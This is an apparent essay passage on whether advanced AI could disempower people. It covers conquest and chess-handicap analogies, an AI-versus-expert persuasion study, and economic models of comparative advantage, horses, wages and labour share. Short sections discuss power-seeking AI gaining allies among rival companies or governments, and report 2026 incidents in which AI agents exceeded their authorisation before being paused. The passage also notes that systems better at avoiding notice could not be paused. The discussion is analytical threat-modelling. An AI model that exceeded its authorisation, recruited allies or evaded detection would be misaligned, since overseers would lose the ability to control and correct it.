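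Disease doesn't explain Albuquerque's victories, because people around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same infections as Europeans for centuries. He won with better ships and guns, but he won harbours and came nowhere near conquering India. Failed expeditions are also easy to forget. Juan Ponce de León died in 1521 of a wound he got trying to settle Florida. The Mapuche of southern Chile killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent for about three more centuries.

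These conquests show how a small party can win by exploiting other people's quarrels, though they are not evidence about intelligence, since the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans had sensible reasons to help Cortés, and Spain rewarded them with privileges, but they did not get to decide who ruled Mexico. Power-seeking AI systems might find allies in the same way, among companies or governments trying to get ahead of their rivals.

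Most of the colonies that AI Impacts cites against the second species argument regained their independence. In the early twentieth century about a thousand senior officials, most of them British, governed some 300 million people in India. They depended on Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who could withdraw their cooperation and increasingly did. In Australia and most of North America, settlers came in large numbers and had little need for the original inhabitants' work, and those inhabitants never got their countries back. Colonial independence is therefore a reassuring precedent only as long as machines need people.

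### Chess with pieces missing

Chess is a cleaner test of skill against resources because both are easy to measure. The best engines have been far stronger than any person for about two decades, so people now play them with a handicap, such as the engine starting with fewer pieces. In 2016 the engine Komodo gave Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, small advantages such as an extra pawn, and still won the match 2.5–1.5. In 2020 Komodo started without one of its knights against the grandmaster David Smerdon, a much weaker player than Nakamura, and lost 5–1.

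So a knight outweighed all of Komodo's extra skill. But engines normally choose moves as if the opponent will find the best reply, which works poorly when they are behind. Programmers have since trained versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play people with a material handicap. These versions avoid exchanges, keep the position complicated and wait for mistakes. They have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight, although people do better against them with more time to think. How much material a given amount of skill can make up for depends partly on how well the stronger player understands the weaker one's habits.

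A chess engine loses if its handicap is too large, and with only its king left it can't win at all. It is hard to say how large a handicap AI would start with. People currently own nearly everything, which looks like a much bigger lead than a knight. But AI might overcome a larger handicap than a chess engine could, because an engine can't invent a new piece or persuade its opponent to give one up.

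### AI against expert persuaders

A machine that could talk people into things could have power over them without resources of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest, or at forecasting events such as elections. They think chance limits how well anyone can do at either task, and that people are already close to that limit.

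The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a person or an AI arguing for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

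The human persuaders included 87 of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
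|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI for eight hours and see what it would have said in their place. Afterwards they still trailed it by 4.1 points, and their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers estimated the individual persuasiveness of 275 people in these rounds, and none convincingly beat the AI's average.

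The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did only as well as the coached debaters. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Whether the claims were true hardly mattered, and participants were largely unable to tell which were.

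In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. A few months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. A short-lived effect still matters if the listener votes or signs a contract the same day.

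So it was clearly possible to do better than trained people at persuading strangers in writing. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which concerns people acting against their own interest. They had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up £20 to charity, because people often give to charity willingly. Giving up £1 is even less of a sacrifice. The participants had also volunteered for paid conversations with strangers, whereas someone trying to stop a colleague from doing something disastrous would have the advantage of being known and trusted.

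The AI in these experiments argued for whatever the researchers told it to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the power might go to those who can afford the best systems, or to the companies that build them and decide which positions they will argue for. In that case, the AI's superior persuasion would give power over people to its users or developers, not to the AI itself.

### Control in 2026

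In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their authorisation. The companies had lost some control, because they had not chosen what the agents did, and in one case OpenAI took about a week to establish that its own agents were responsible. But they still had enough control to stop training, and both paused some of it for a time.

This is some evidence against the view that AI will obey people until it far surpasses them, because these agents exceeded their instructions without being better than people at everything. It is also evidence that the owners of the computers still have more power than the agents. We can't infer much from either point about systems that are better at avoiding notice, since nobody can pause a system over something they haven't detected. Pausing also costs money, and a company will be less willing to do it if it thinks a rival is about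 to overtake it.

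## Does comparative advantage guarantee people paid work?

Even if AI agents never escape their owners' control, people could lose bargaining power because machines do their jobs for less. Many economists doubt that this would leave people without paid work, even if machines became better than people at everything. Their main reason is comparative advantage, a principle about trade that David Ricardo set out in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817).

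Ricardo imagined that England needed 100 workers for a year to make a certain amount of cloth and 120 to make a certain amount of wine. Portugal needed only 90 for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine, so it had an absolute advantage in both, meaning it could make more of either with the same labour. But England's 120 wine workers could have made 1.2 times that amount of cloth instead, while Portugal's 80 could have made only about 0.9 times. Portugal gave up less cloth to make the wine, so it had the comparative advantage in wine, and England had it in cloth. Both countries could have more of both goods if each made the one in which it had the comparative advantage and traded for the other.

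Each side has a comparative advantage in something unless one side is better at everything by exactly the same factor. A person who is worse than a machine at every job is still less far behind it at some jobs than at others.

### Reports and meals

Suppose an hour of compute, with the robots it needs, can produce 1,000 reports or 100 meals, while a person can produce one report or five meals in an hour.

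| | An hour of compute | An hour of a person's time |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 | 1 |
| Meals | 100 | 5 |
| Reports given up for each meal | 10 | 0.2 |

The machine is 1,000 times better than the person at writing reports and 20 times better at cooking meals, so the person has the comparative advantage in meals. If she cooks for an hour, she frees three minutes of the machine's time, which is enough for it to write 50 reports. She would add only one report by spending that hour writing.

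We can work out her wage from what the machine would cost. An employer who wants five meals can hire her for an hour or rent 5/100 of an hour of compute. If AI also makes meals, competition lowers their price to the cost of making them with AI, so her hour is worth 5/100 of the rent for an hour of compute.

| Rent for an hour of compute | Price of a meal | Her hourly wage for cooking | Her hourly wage for writing reports |
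|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $40 | $200 | $4 |
| $40 | $0.40 | $2 | $0.04 |
| $1 | $0.01 | $0.05 | $0.001 |

In every row she should cook, and AI should write the reports. The principle settles who does what, but it is equally consistent with $200 an hour and with five cents. If compute were too busy elsewhere to make any meals, people would compete only with one another to cook, and the wage could end up anywhere between the last two columns. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, an essay on LessWrong, likewise points out that comparative advantage implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. (The economist Pascual Restrepo builds a similar link between wages and the value of compute into a model of a whole economy.)

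A low wage would matter less if everything were cheap. In the example, an hour's cooking always buys five machine-cooked meals, because the wage and the price of meals fall together. But rent doesn't fall just because the price of compute does. At $2 an hour, eight hours of cooking earn her $16, which won't pay for a room that costs $20 a day. So her standard of living depends on how the price of compute compares with the prices of things that compute can't easily produce, such as land.

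### Noah Smith's argument from scarce compute

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist and blogger Noah Smith (2024) thinks people could end up in a situation like the top row of that table. He accepts that AI may someday be better than people at every conceivable task, but still thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that the vast majority of people will have well-paid work.

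He gives the example of an investor who types faster than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway, because the investor's time is limited and an hour he spends typing is an hour not spent on deals. AI has a similar limit, since the world has only so much compute at any given time. Suppose a unit of compute could produce $1,000 of value by doing a doctor's appointment or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, while a human doctor could produce $200 by doing the appointment. Using the compute for the appointment would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering. The doctor's other options are worth far less than the compute's, so she should see the patient.

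Smith adds that AI could make everyone much richer. If average income reached $10 million a year, customers would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 to see a doctor, and the jobs people still did would pay well.

Readers told him that he had underestimated how cheap compute would become. He replied that comparative advantage would still matter at any level of abundance. As the amount of AI grows, he argued, society produces more and demands more AI, so it gives up more by using AI for anything but its best uses.

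That is the weakest part of Smith's case. What people can charge depends on the least valuable job that compute is still doing, and as compute becomes more plentiful, it takes on less valuable jobs. Once AI has done all the engineering worth $2,000, it moves on to the appointments worth $1,000. Suppose there is so much compute that the next unit can earn only $100. AI appointments then sell for about $100, and a human doctor who achieves a fifth as much in an hour can charge about $20, even though AI's total contribution could be enormous. Smith is right that richer societies want more compute, but its price rises only if demand grows faster than supply. For decades, people have spent increasing amounts on computing while the price of any given calculation has collapsed.

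When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he said many readers had missed the word "possible". He thinks people keep good jobs if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people in the same way. A shortage of chips might do this, or a law restricting how much land and energy data centres can use.

### Building more compute

Steve Newman, a programmer who helped create Google Docs, asked Smith why anyone would leave compute scarce. In Newman's *Conversation with Noah Smith* (2024), a published email exchange, he imagines a planetary overlord who cares only about material wealth. The overlord could spend resources on feeding and housing human workers, or on chip factories, solar panels and mining robots that would soon pay for themselves. Farmland could hold solar panels, and the electricity that lights people's homes could power construction. Newman grants that compute is always limited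 in the short run, but he doesn't see why it would stay limited.

Smith had pointed to Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. If a shortage of factories limits compute, AI's owners can't get more compute just by buying up people's electricity. Newman answered that the world could still build more factories, of an older type if necessary, and Smith agreed. Smith said he didn't know whether the limit would last and that it depended on the technology.

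Ricardo's account of trade assumed that English owners kept their capital in England because they distrusted foreign governments and disliked leaving home. If capital and labour moved freely, he wrote, it would be better for English capitalists, and for consumers in both countries, to make both the wine and the cloth in Portugal. A company choosing between a kitchen for human cooks and a robot kitchen faces no such barrier. It can put all its capital into the robot kitchen, and the cooks can't follow the capital as workers in Ricardo's example could by moving to Portugal. Ricardo also concluded, in a chapter he added to the 1821 edition of his *Principles*, that machines could injure the labouring class.

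People also need some of the same resources as AI. Smith accepts that AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until others could not afford fuel or even food. He gives two cases where markets sent resources to distant buyers at the expense of people nearby. Agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves households short, and the growing of cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century. He expects most governments to step in before AI causes anything similar. Newman, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* (2024), points out that Smith has moved from an argument about what economics guarantees to one about what governments would prevent.

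Newman's essay also covers the drawbacks of employing people. Explaining a job to a person may take longer than the AI would need to do it. People may waste valuable materials or make costly mistakes. They may also not retrain fast enough when the jobs they are relatively good at keep changing. Smith shares this last worry, and imagines medicine passing from people to AI and back again within ten years, after the medical schools have withered.

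Lower quality alone doesn't have to put people out of work, because customers often accept a worse product at a lower price. But a wage can't fall below zero to make up for expensive mistakes. In the example with compute at $40 an hour, the cook's work is worth $2 an hour. If she wastes $3 more in ingredients each hour than a machine would, an employer would lose money even if she worked for free, so she has no job despite her comparative advantage in meals.

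Smith and Newman ended up agreeing on most of this. People should have plenty of work if nature or governments limit how many AIs the world can make and run. They might not need jobs if governments shared out the wealth, for instance by nationalising natural resources and paying everyone a dividend. Without such limits or redistribution, a potentially large part of the population would become very poor. Smith added that this would happen only if AI could replace human skills of every kind. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* gives the example of radiologists, who still talk to patients and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment even where software reads the X-ray better. But that example involves AI that can do only part of a job, whereas AGI, by definition, could do all of it.

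### Horses

Horses had a comparative advantage too, but machines still replaced most of them. The Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses several times. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he pointed out that while tractors were replacing horses, dividing the harvest by the falling number of horses would have shown their "productivity" rising steadily. Output per worker can therefore rise while employers are getting rid of workers. In 1982, he wrote that computers were taking over mental work as earlier machines had taken over physical work, and that human labour might not remain the "principal factor of production" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016).

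So far he has been wrong about people. Unemployment in the United States passed 10% in 1982 and has mostly been far lower since. But for most of the nineteenth century, anyone predicting that horses would lose their work would also have been wrong. *Learning more from horse employment history* (2025), an economist's essay on LessWrong, describes what happened. Some people expected canals to need far fewer horses, because a horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, but people transported much more once it became cheaper. Railways then put long-distance coaches out of business. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one in 1833. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because horses were needed to take all the railway passengers and goods to and from the stations.

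Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) reports that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. By 1960 three million were left. The engines that replaced them took a long time to match them at every job. Early tractors were too big to work among growing crops, and a 1915 sales booklet assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs. A tractor that could do much of this work went on sale in 1924. Even in 1940 most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor.

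The essay on LessWrong uses an example to show why comparative advantage did not save the horse. A horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. In the time each takes to plough an acre, the horse could haul 5 ton-miles and the tractor 10, so the horse should plough. The tractor can then haul an extra 10 ton-miles. If hauling pays 5 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds 50 cents a day to the farm's income. A farmer whose horse costs 60 cents a day to keep is better off without it.

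Cheaper goods didn't rescue horses either. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which in effect greatly raised horses' real wages. In the discussion under the essay, its author suggests that the other costs of keeping a horse, such as shelter and the farmer's time, stayed high. Smith gives a similar explanation, in which city land for stables was one of the things that became scarce. The $20 room is the equivalent cost in the earlier example of the cook.

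Many economists have reassured people about work with arguments that would have applied equally to horses. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues wrote in 2015 that comparative advantage "strongly suggests" that most workers will still have useful tasks. In a reply published by the World Economic Forum (2015), Brad DeLong wished that they had discussed "peak horse". Economists usually argue that machines make goods cheaper and customers spend the savings on other things, which creates new jobs. DeLong pointed out that the same argument applies to the oats, apples and grooming that a horse needs to live.

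### How people differ from horses

Brynjolfsson and McAfee say Leontief overlooked that people, unlike horses, want some services from other people, can own capital, and can vote or revolt. But Leontief had already considered voting. He wrote in 1979 that "human beings are not horses", since they can reason and vote. Votes and revolts might protect people's incomes through politics, but that doesn't mean the market will provide paid work.

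Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, makes a case that relies more on markets. In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025), he argued that people's work would keep some value. Critics replied that it might still be worth less than the cost of staying alive. He answered them in *What About The Horses?* (2025) with three differences between people and horses.

Tabarrok argues that people are not perfect substitutes for AI. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes only if one is better than the other by the same factor at every task. The forecaster Matthew Barnett assumes this of AI and people in a simple model. Tabarrok thinks engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything, whereas AI might do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists. When the factors differ, more AI lets each person produce more by specialising. He admits that this doesn't guarantee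 higher wages, because the price of what people make could fall by more than their output rises.

His account of horses also looks wrong. One commenter on Tabarrok's essay notes that horses can reproduce, find their own food and repair themselves, which engines can't. For years horses were also better than tractors at light jobs. They were imperfect substitutes for engines, and they still disappeared from farms. A likely reason, given by another commenter, is that manufacturers could produce engines faster and more cheaply than anyone could breed horses. A person takes about 20 years to raise, so AI's owners could probably add AIs much faster than the human population could grow.

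Tabarrok's better argument is that people, unlike horses, can use technology and capital. Farmers still earn a living although food has become very cheap, because each of them produces so much more with a tractor. Tabarrok originally argued that comparative advantage explained why less skilled workers grew richer over the past few centuries, even as they competed with more and more people who were better at every job. In the later essay, he attributes most of that growth to better technology and more capital.

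But the best place for new capital may be a machine that needs nobody to operate it. The author of the horse essay sketches a model in which investors choose between equipment for people to use and fully automatic equipment, and move their money until both earn the same return. With the usual assumption that workers get two-thirds of the income from production that uses people, the model implies that

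wage growth = 1.5 × (growth in the productivity of work with people) − 0.5 × (growth in the productivity of automatic equipment)

If the first kind of productivity grows by 2% a year and the second by 3%, wages rise by 1.5% a year. If the second grows by 10%, wages fall by 2% a year, even though people's tools are improving as fast as before, because investors have moved their money elsewhere and each worker has less equipment. Wages avoid falling only if technology for people improves at least a third as fast as technology that replaces them. Tabarrok may be right that this will happen, but people's ability to drive tractors isn't enough to show it.

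He also expects people to own the AIs and to spend much of the income on one another. Search engines have saved office workers a great deal of time, but people spend the gains in restaurants and on healthcare, and hardly any on searching. As automated goods become almost free, a growing share of spending could go to whatever is hardest to automate, including things people want because a person made them.

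A small share of spending might be enough to sustain people's earnings. Workers in rich countries now receive somewhat more than half of national income. If AI raised total income tenfold, the AI's owners would need to spend only 5 or 6% of that income on human services for people to earn as much in total as they do today. Those workers would have bargaining power, because a machine could not replace a waiter whom customers like or a tennis player they want to watch.

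The total could go to very few people, though, since millions can watch the same tennis player. Horses kept the jobs that only horses can do, such as racing and giving pony rides, but there are few of those jobs. Brynjolfsson and McAfee think the wish for human contact is the strongest reason to expect human work to survive, but that it may well not provide enough work for everyone. Ownership is also very unequal. They quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorest half of a society generally owns little more than 5% of its wealth. Even if humans own the AIs, the owners would mostly be people outside that half.

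Tabarrok says his argument is not a mathematical deduction. He would worry most about robots with roughly human intelligence that were fairly expensive to run. They could replace many workers without making the world rich enough to create much demand for those workers' services.

### From a job to a living

A defender of comparative advantage who wants to reach a conclusion about living standards has to show that wages will cover the cost of living. For work that AI also does, the condition is

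(h ÷ a) × r − c ≥ s

Here h is what a person makes in an hour, a is what a machine makes in an hour of compute, and r is the rent for that compute. The extra cost of employing the person for an hour is c, and s is what she must earn per hour to live. In the cooking example, h is 5, a is 100 and r is $40, so she can earn $2 an hour minus c. Comparative advantage helps to choose the job with the largest h ÷ a, but it doesn't determine r, c or s.

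Better machines would lower the cook's wage unless the rent for compute rose too. If robots learned to cook 200 meals in an hour of compute, the rent would have to double to $80 to keep her wage at $2. Smith's optimism therefore requires rent to rise as fast as compute improves, even while investors have strong reasons to build more. That could easily happen for some years, because chip factories and power stations take years to build, but it is much harder to believe that it would continue permanently.

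A defender could instead argue that s will fall, but would have to explain why housing, land and energy would become cheaper while AI's owners are competing for them. If customers will pay extra for a person, the formula doesn't apply, because the machine's output is a different product. The defender then needs evidence about how many jobs like this there will be and how much of their income AI's owners will spend on that work.

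Smith's fallback is a law that limits the energy going to data centres. It could work because it would keep r high and s low, but it would have to survive lobbying by the owners of what might by then be the world's most valuable industry.

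## What happens to wages and labour's share of income if machines can do all work?

Comparative advantage does not determine what people's jobs will pay, so several economists have built models of a whole economy to work it out. The models cover both the level of wages, meaning what a day's work can buy, and the labour share, meaning the part of national income paid to people for their work. Wages can rise while the labour share falls, if other incomes grow faster.

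### AGI as extra workers

Matthew Barnett's argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) starts from a standard formula for national output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as machinery and buildings, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to one, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. In a competitive market, the wage equals the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more unit of work. In this formula, the wage is a × Y ÷ L.

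Barnett treats each AGI as one more worker. Suppose that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and that AGI makes the workforce 100 times as large.

| What changes | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the labour | 16 times as high | falls by 84% |
| 100 times the labour and capital | 63 times as high | falls by 37% |
| The same, and technology improves 1.6-fold | 100 times as high | stays the same |

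In the first case, 100 times as many workers share the same machines and land, and the wage falls to 100^(−0.4), or 16%, of its old level. If capital also grows 100-fold, only land stays fixed, and the wage falls to 100^(−0.1), or 63%.

Even when better technology offsets the fall in wages, people's share of national income drops from 60% to 0.6%. Under the formula, labour always receives 60% of output, but 99 of every 100 workers are now AGIs, whose owners collect their pay.

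Wages also fall relative to land rents. Rents rise in line with output, so when technology has brought the wage back to its old level, rents are 100 times as high and a day's pay rents a hundredth as much land. Better technology can't change this, because in the formula it raises wages and rents by the same factor.

Barnett thinks AGIs may at first multiply faster than the factories and railways they need. Doubling the American railway network would be a huge project, while the world's computing capacity doubles every few years. But AGIs could also speed up construction and research, so he thinks wages may well rise for many years. Eventually he expects innovation to run out. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

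Once technology stops improving, more AGIs would push wages down, much as growing populations did before the Industrial Revolution. In those days wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and labour became scarce again. AGIs would remove that floor, because their owners would keep running them at any wage that covered their operating costs.

Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. He guessed these figures rather than deriving them from the formula. A shortage of land alone is unlikely to push wages that low by 2045, because even if labour and capital both grew a millionfold, technology would have to improve only about fourfold to keep wages level. A shortage of machines and buildings is a more likely cause of a crash within 20 years. Barnett is still broadly optimistic about people's welfare,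 since he expects investments, welfare payments and charity to make up for lost wages.

The result depends heavily on counting AI as labour. Economists count other machines as capital, and multiplying capital alone by 100 in the same formula would raise wages about fourfold. Past machines raised wages because they needed people to work with them, so whether AI should be counted as labour or capital depends on how much work still needs a person.

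### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, include that question in a model that breaks all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' faces. Machines can do every task up to some limit on this ranking, and the limit rises as computing improves. Output requires all the tasks, and plenty of one does not easily make up for a shortage of another.

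Automating a task pushes wages up by letting plentiful machines do more, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also pushes wages down by crowding people into fewer tasks, which makes their work less scarce. The next table shows one of Korinek and Suh's examples, in which the economy has ten times as much capital as labour (measured by how much of an automated task each could do). Output and wages both start at 1.

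| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | nearly 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise almost sevenfold by the time machines do 82% of tasks, then lose 85% of their value by the time machines do 91%. At the peak, the tasks that only people can do limit how much gets produced, so those tasks pay very well. By 91%, so few of them are left that some people have to do work that machines also do, and the market pays people no more than machines. Anyone who judged automation by its effect on wages up to the peak would have expected wages to keep rising.

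More investment postpones the fall. If the economy had 100 times as much capital as labour, wages would hit bottom at 99% automation instead of 91%. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. With the numbers they chose for their simulations, it has these long-run results:

| Yearly decline in the share of tasks that need people | Yearly growth in wages |
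|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| Over 18% | none, after a collapse |

We shouldn't take these thresholds literally. They are so high because capital in the simulations can grow by 18% a year, which no large economy has ever sustained. But the pattern is plausible. Faster automation helps wages until investment can't keep up. With a decline of 15% a year, wages grow by 6% and output by 18%, so the labour share shrinks towards zero while workers get richer. (Korinek and Suh's paper gives the limit in this case as one, evidently a slip.)

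This wage growth requires a supply of difficult human tasks that never runs out, which Korinek and Suh assume in their "business as usual" scenario, where wages and output both rise by about 2% a year indefinitely. In their baseline AGI scenario, human tasks have a maximum difficulty, and machines reach it in 20 years. Wages rise a little, then collapse before the last task is automated. They settle about 64% below their starting level while output grows by 18% a year. If machines need only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last scenario, AI automates a large batch of tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

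Korinek and Suh expect a maximum because the human brain has finite computing power. AGI has by definition reached that maximum, so the hopeful scenarios describe a world without AGI. Writers about gradual disempowerment sometimes rely on the baseline AGI scenario. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham traces the one chart in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, to that scenario, so the chart assumes full automation.

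Korinek and Suh also extend their model in two ways, with opposite effects on wages. If a fixed input such as land or minerals earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and after 25 years people earn no more than machines. If machines automate research as well as production, technology can improve so fast that wages soar even after full automation, though the labour share still declines. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two extensions in one model, but they think fixed inputs will probably eventually limit both production and research.

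If people differ in the hardest task they can do, machines would catch up with the less skilled first, so some workers would lose out before others. A shrinking group at the top could then earn more and more while everyone else's wages fell to the cost of having a machine do the same work.

### Wages as the price of replacement compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) looks at where an economy ends up if it has AGI and its compute grows without limit. He measures each person's work by the compute needed to replicate it, which is finite once AGI exists, though possibly enormous.

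Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if, without more of it, either the economy would stop growing or the price of that work would rise without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, moving goods, science and national defence. He calls other work supplementary, because the economy can grow even if the amount of it stays the same. This may include crafts, hospitality, literature and, he suggests, academic economics.

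He concludes that machines will eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. This is consistent with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which doesn't require both sides to specialise completely. If two countries trade two goods and one country is far larger, the larger one makes both and its costs set their relative price. Similarly, suppose people grew all the food and machines did everything else. If compute increased a thousandfold, there would be vastly more of everything except food, and food would become so expensive that using some of the compute for farming would be profitable.

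After that, a person's work is worth the compute it saves. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

output = v × (total compute + the compute needed to replace all the workers)

Here v is the value of what one unit of compute produces. Before AGI, compute and human skill multiply each other's effects, so better machines make people more productive. In this formula their effects only add, so doubling the compute doesn't make a worker more productive. Her wage is v times the compute needed to replace her. If she can do several jobs, the one that takes the most compute to replicate sets her wage.

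The rent for compute, on which the cook's wage depended, may fall for a while as compute becomes plentiful, but in Restrepo's model it settles above zero. If nothing else is scarce, doubling compute doubles the output of everything, so each unit of compute remains as useful as before. People doing supplementary work that machines have left to them also keep a wage, but it stays below the cost of replacing them, because otherwise somebody would automate their jobs.

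Wages stop growing while compute keeps growing, so labour's share of income tends to zero. The share can't exceed the compute needed to replace everyone, divided by the sum of that amount and all the compute in the world. Restrepo uses the capacity of the human brain to gauge the compute needed. He cites estimates of up to 10^18 operations per second for one brain, or 8 × 10^27 for eight billion people.

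| World's compute, in operations per second | Highest possible labour share |
|---|---|
| 10^21 (Restrepo's figure for today) | nearly 100% |
| 10^28 | 44% |
| 10^30 | 0.8% |

Reaching 10^28 operations per second would take about 23 doublings of today's compute, so on these figures the labour share might be safe for decades. But software may need much less computing than a brain. A large model of 2025 needs about 1.3 × 10^12 operations per second to produce text at speaking pace. No such model could do all of anybody's work, but if an AI that needed so little computing could replace a person completely, the labour share could be at most about 1% once the world had 10^24 operations per second, only a thousand times today's total. The estimate therefore depends far more on how efficient the software becomes than on how many people there are.

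### Why Barnett and Restrepo disagree about wages

Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before AGI, whereas Barnett expects them to fall eventually. In Restrepo's proof, a small but representative group of workers is sent to a zone without AGI, where they produce what such a group produced before AGI. In a competitive economy, moving them there could not raise total output, so they must already add at least that much outside the zone. Since their wages equal what they add, AGI can't have lowered wages on average.

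The proof holds only if people and compute are the only scarce resources. People in a zone without AGI would also need fields and mines, and would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo's formula leaves out land, which Barnett's includes. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if production needs other finite resources, but he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and points out that wages and land rents together would rise anyway. Barnett's formula gives the same result. When labour and capital both grow 100-fold, people's wages fall by 37% but rents rise 63-fold, so the two together are more than nine times as high. Landowners would gain, but tenants would earn lower wages and pay far higher rent.

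Land is scarce, so Barnett's argument is stronger for the very long run. But his formula also suggests that the scarcity of land lowers wages slowly, so technology could keep them up for a long time. Restrepo's optimism is therefore more reasonable for the first decades, provided that investment keeps pace and the economy can get enough of everything else. Labour's share of income tends to zero in both models.

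In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also question what he compares AGI with. He starts from an economy with no compute, but today's economy is already partly automated, and moving from there to full automation might make workers worse off. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages under full automation are the same as with no automation, but 85% below their peak in between.

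How suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, Restrepo expects workers to move gradually out of each task as machines take it over, and total wages to rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but a better algorithm is needed, firms can replace people as soon as someone finds it. A worker's wage then drops suddenly when machines become able to do the last task that required her skill. Thompson and colleagues expect the limit to differ between tasks.

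They also doubt that compute will grow as Restrepo assumes. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, although the graphics chips that AI runs on kept improving for longer. Between 2014 and 2023, more efficient algorithms helped language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, while more efficient hardware helped as much as a 45-fold increase. Better algorithms could make up for slower progress in chips for a time, but they have theoretical limits too. If both stopped improving, more computing would require proportionally more spending, and Restrepo's final state could be far in the future.

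### Work that people want done by people

All these results would be different if customers insisted on human workers. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement spectators pay to see. Restrepo thinks enough compute can usually make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a superhuman medical system because it wasn't human. Most wouldn't, but that doesn't settle the question for sport, where people still watch sprinters even though motorcycles have been faster for more than a century.

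Society could also reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest, judge and lawmaker "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. But they doubt that all of these jobs would last. If machines became demonstrably fairer than human judges, leaving trials to people might seem indefensible, and robot priests might become hard to tell from human ones. Korinek and Suh also simulate a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually loses almost all of what it could have produced.

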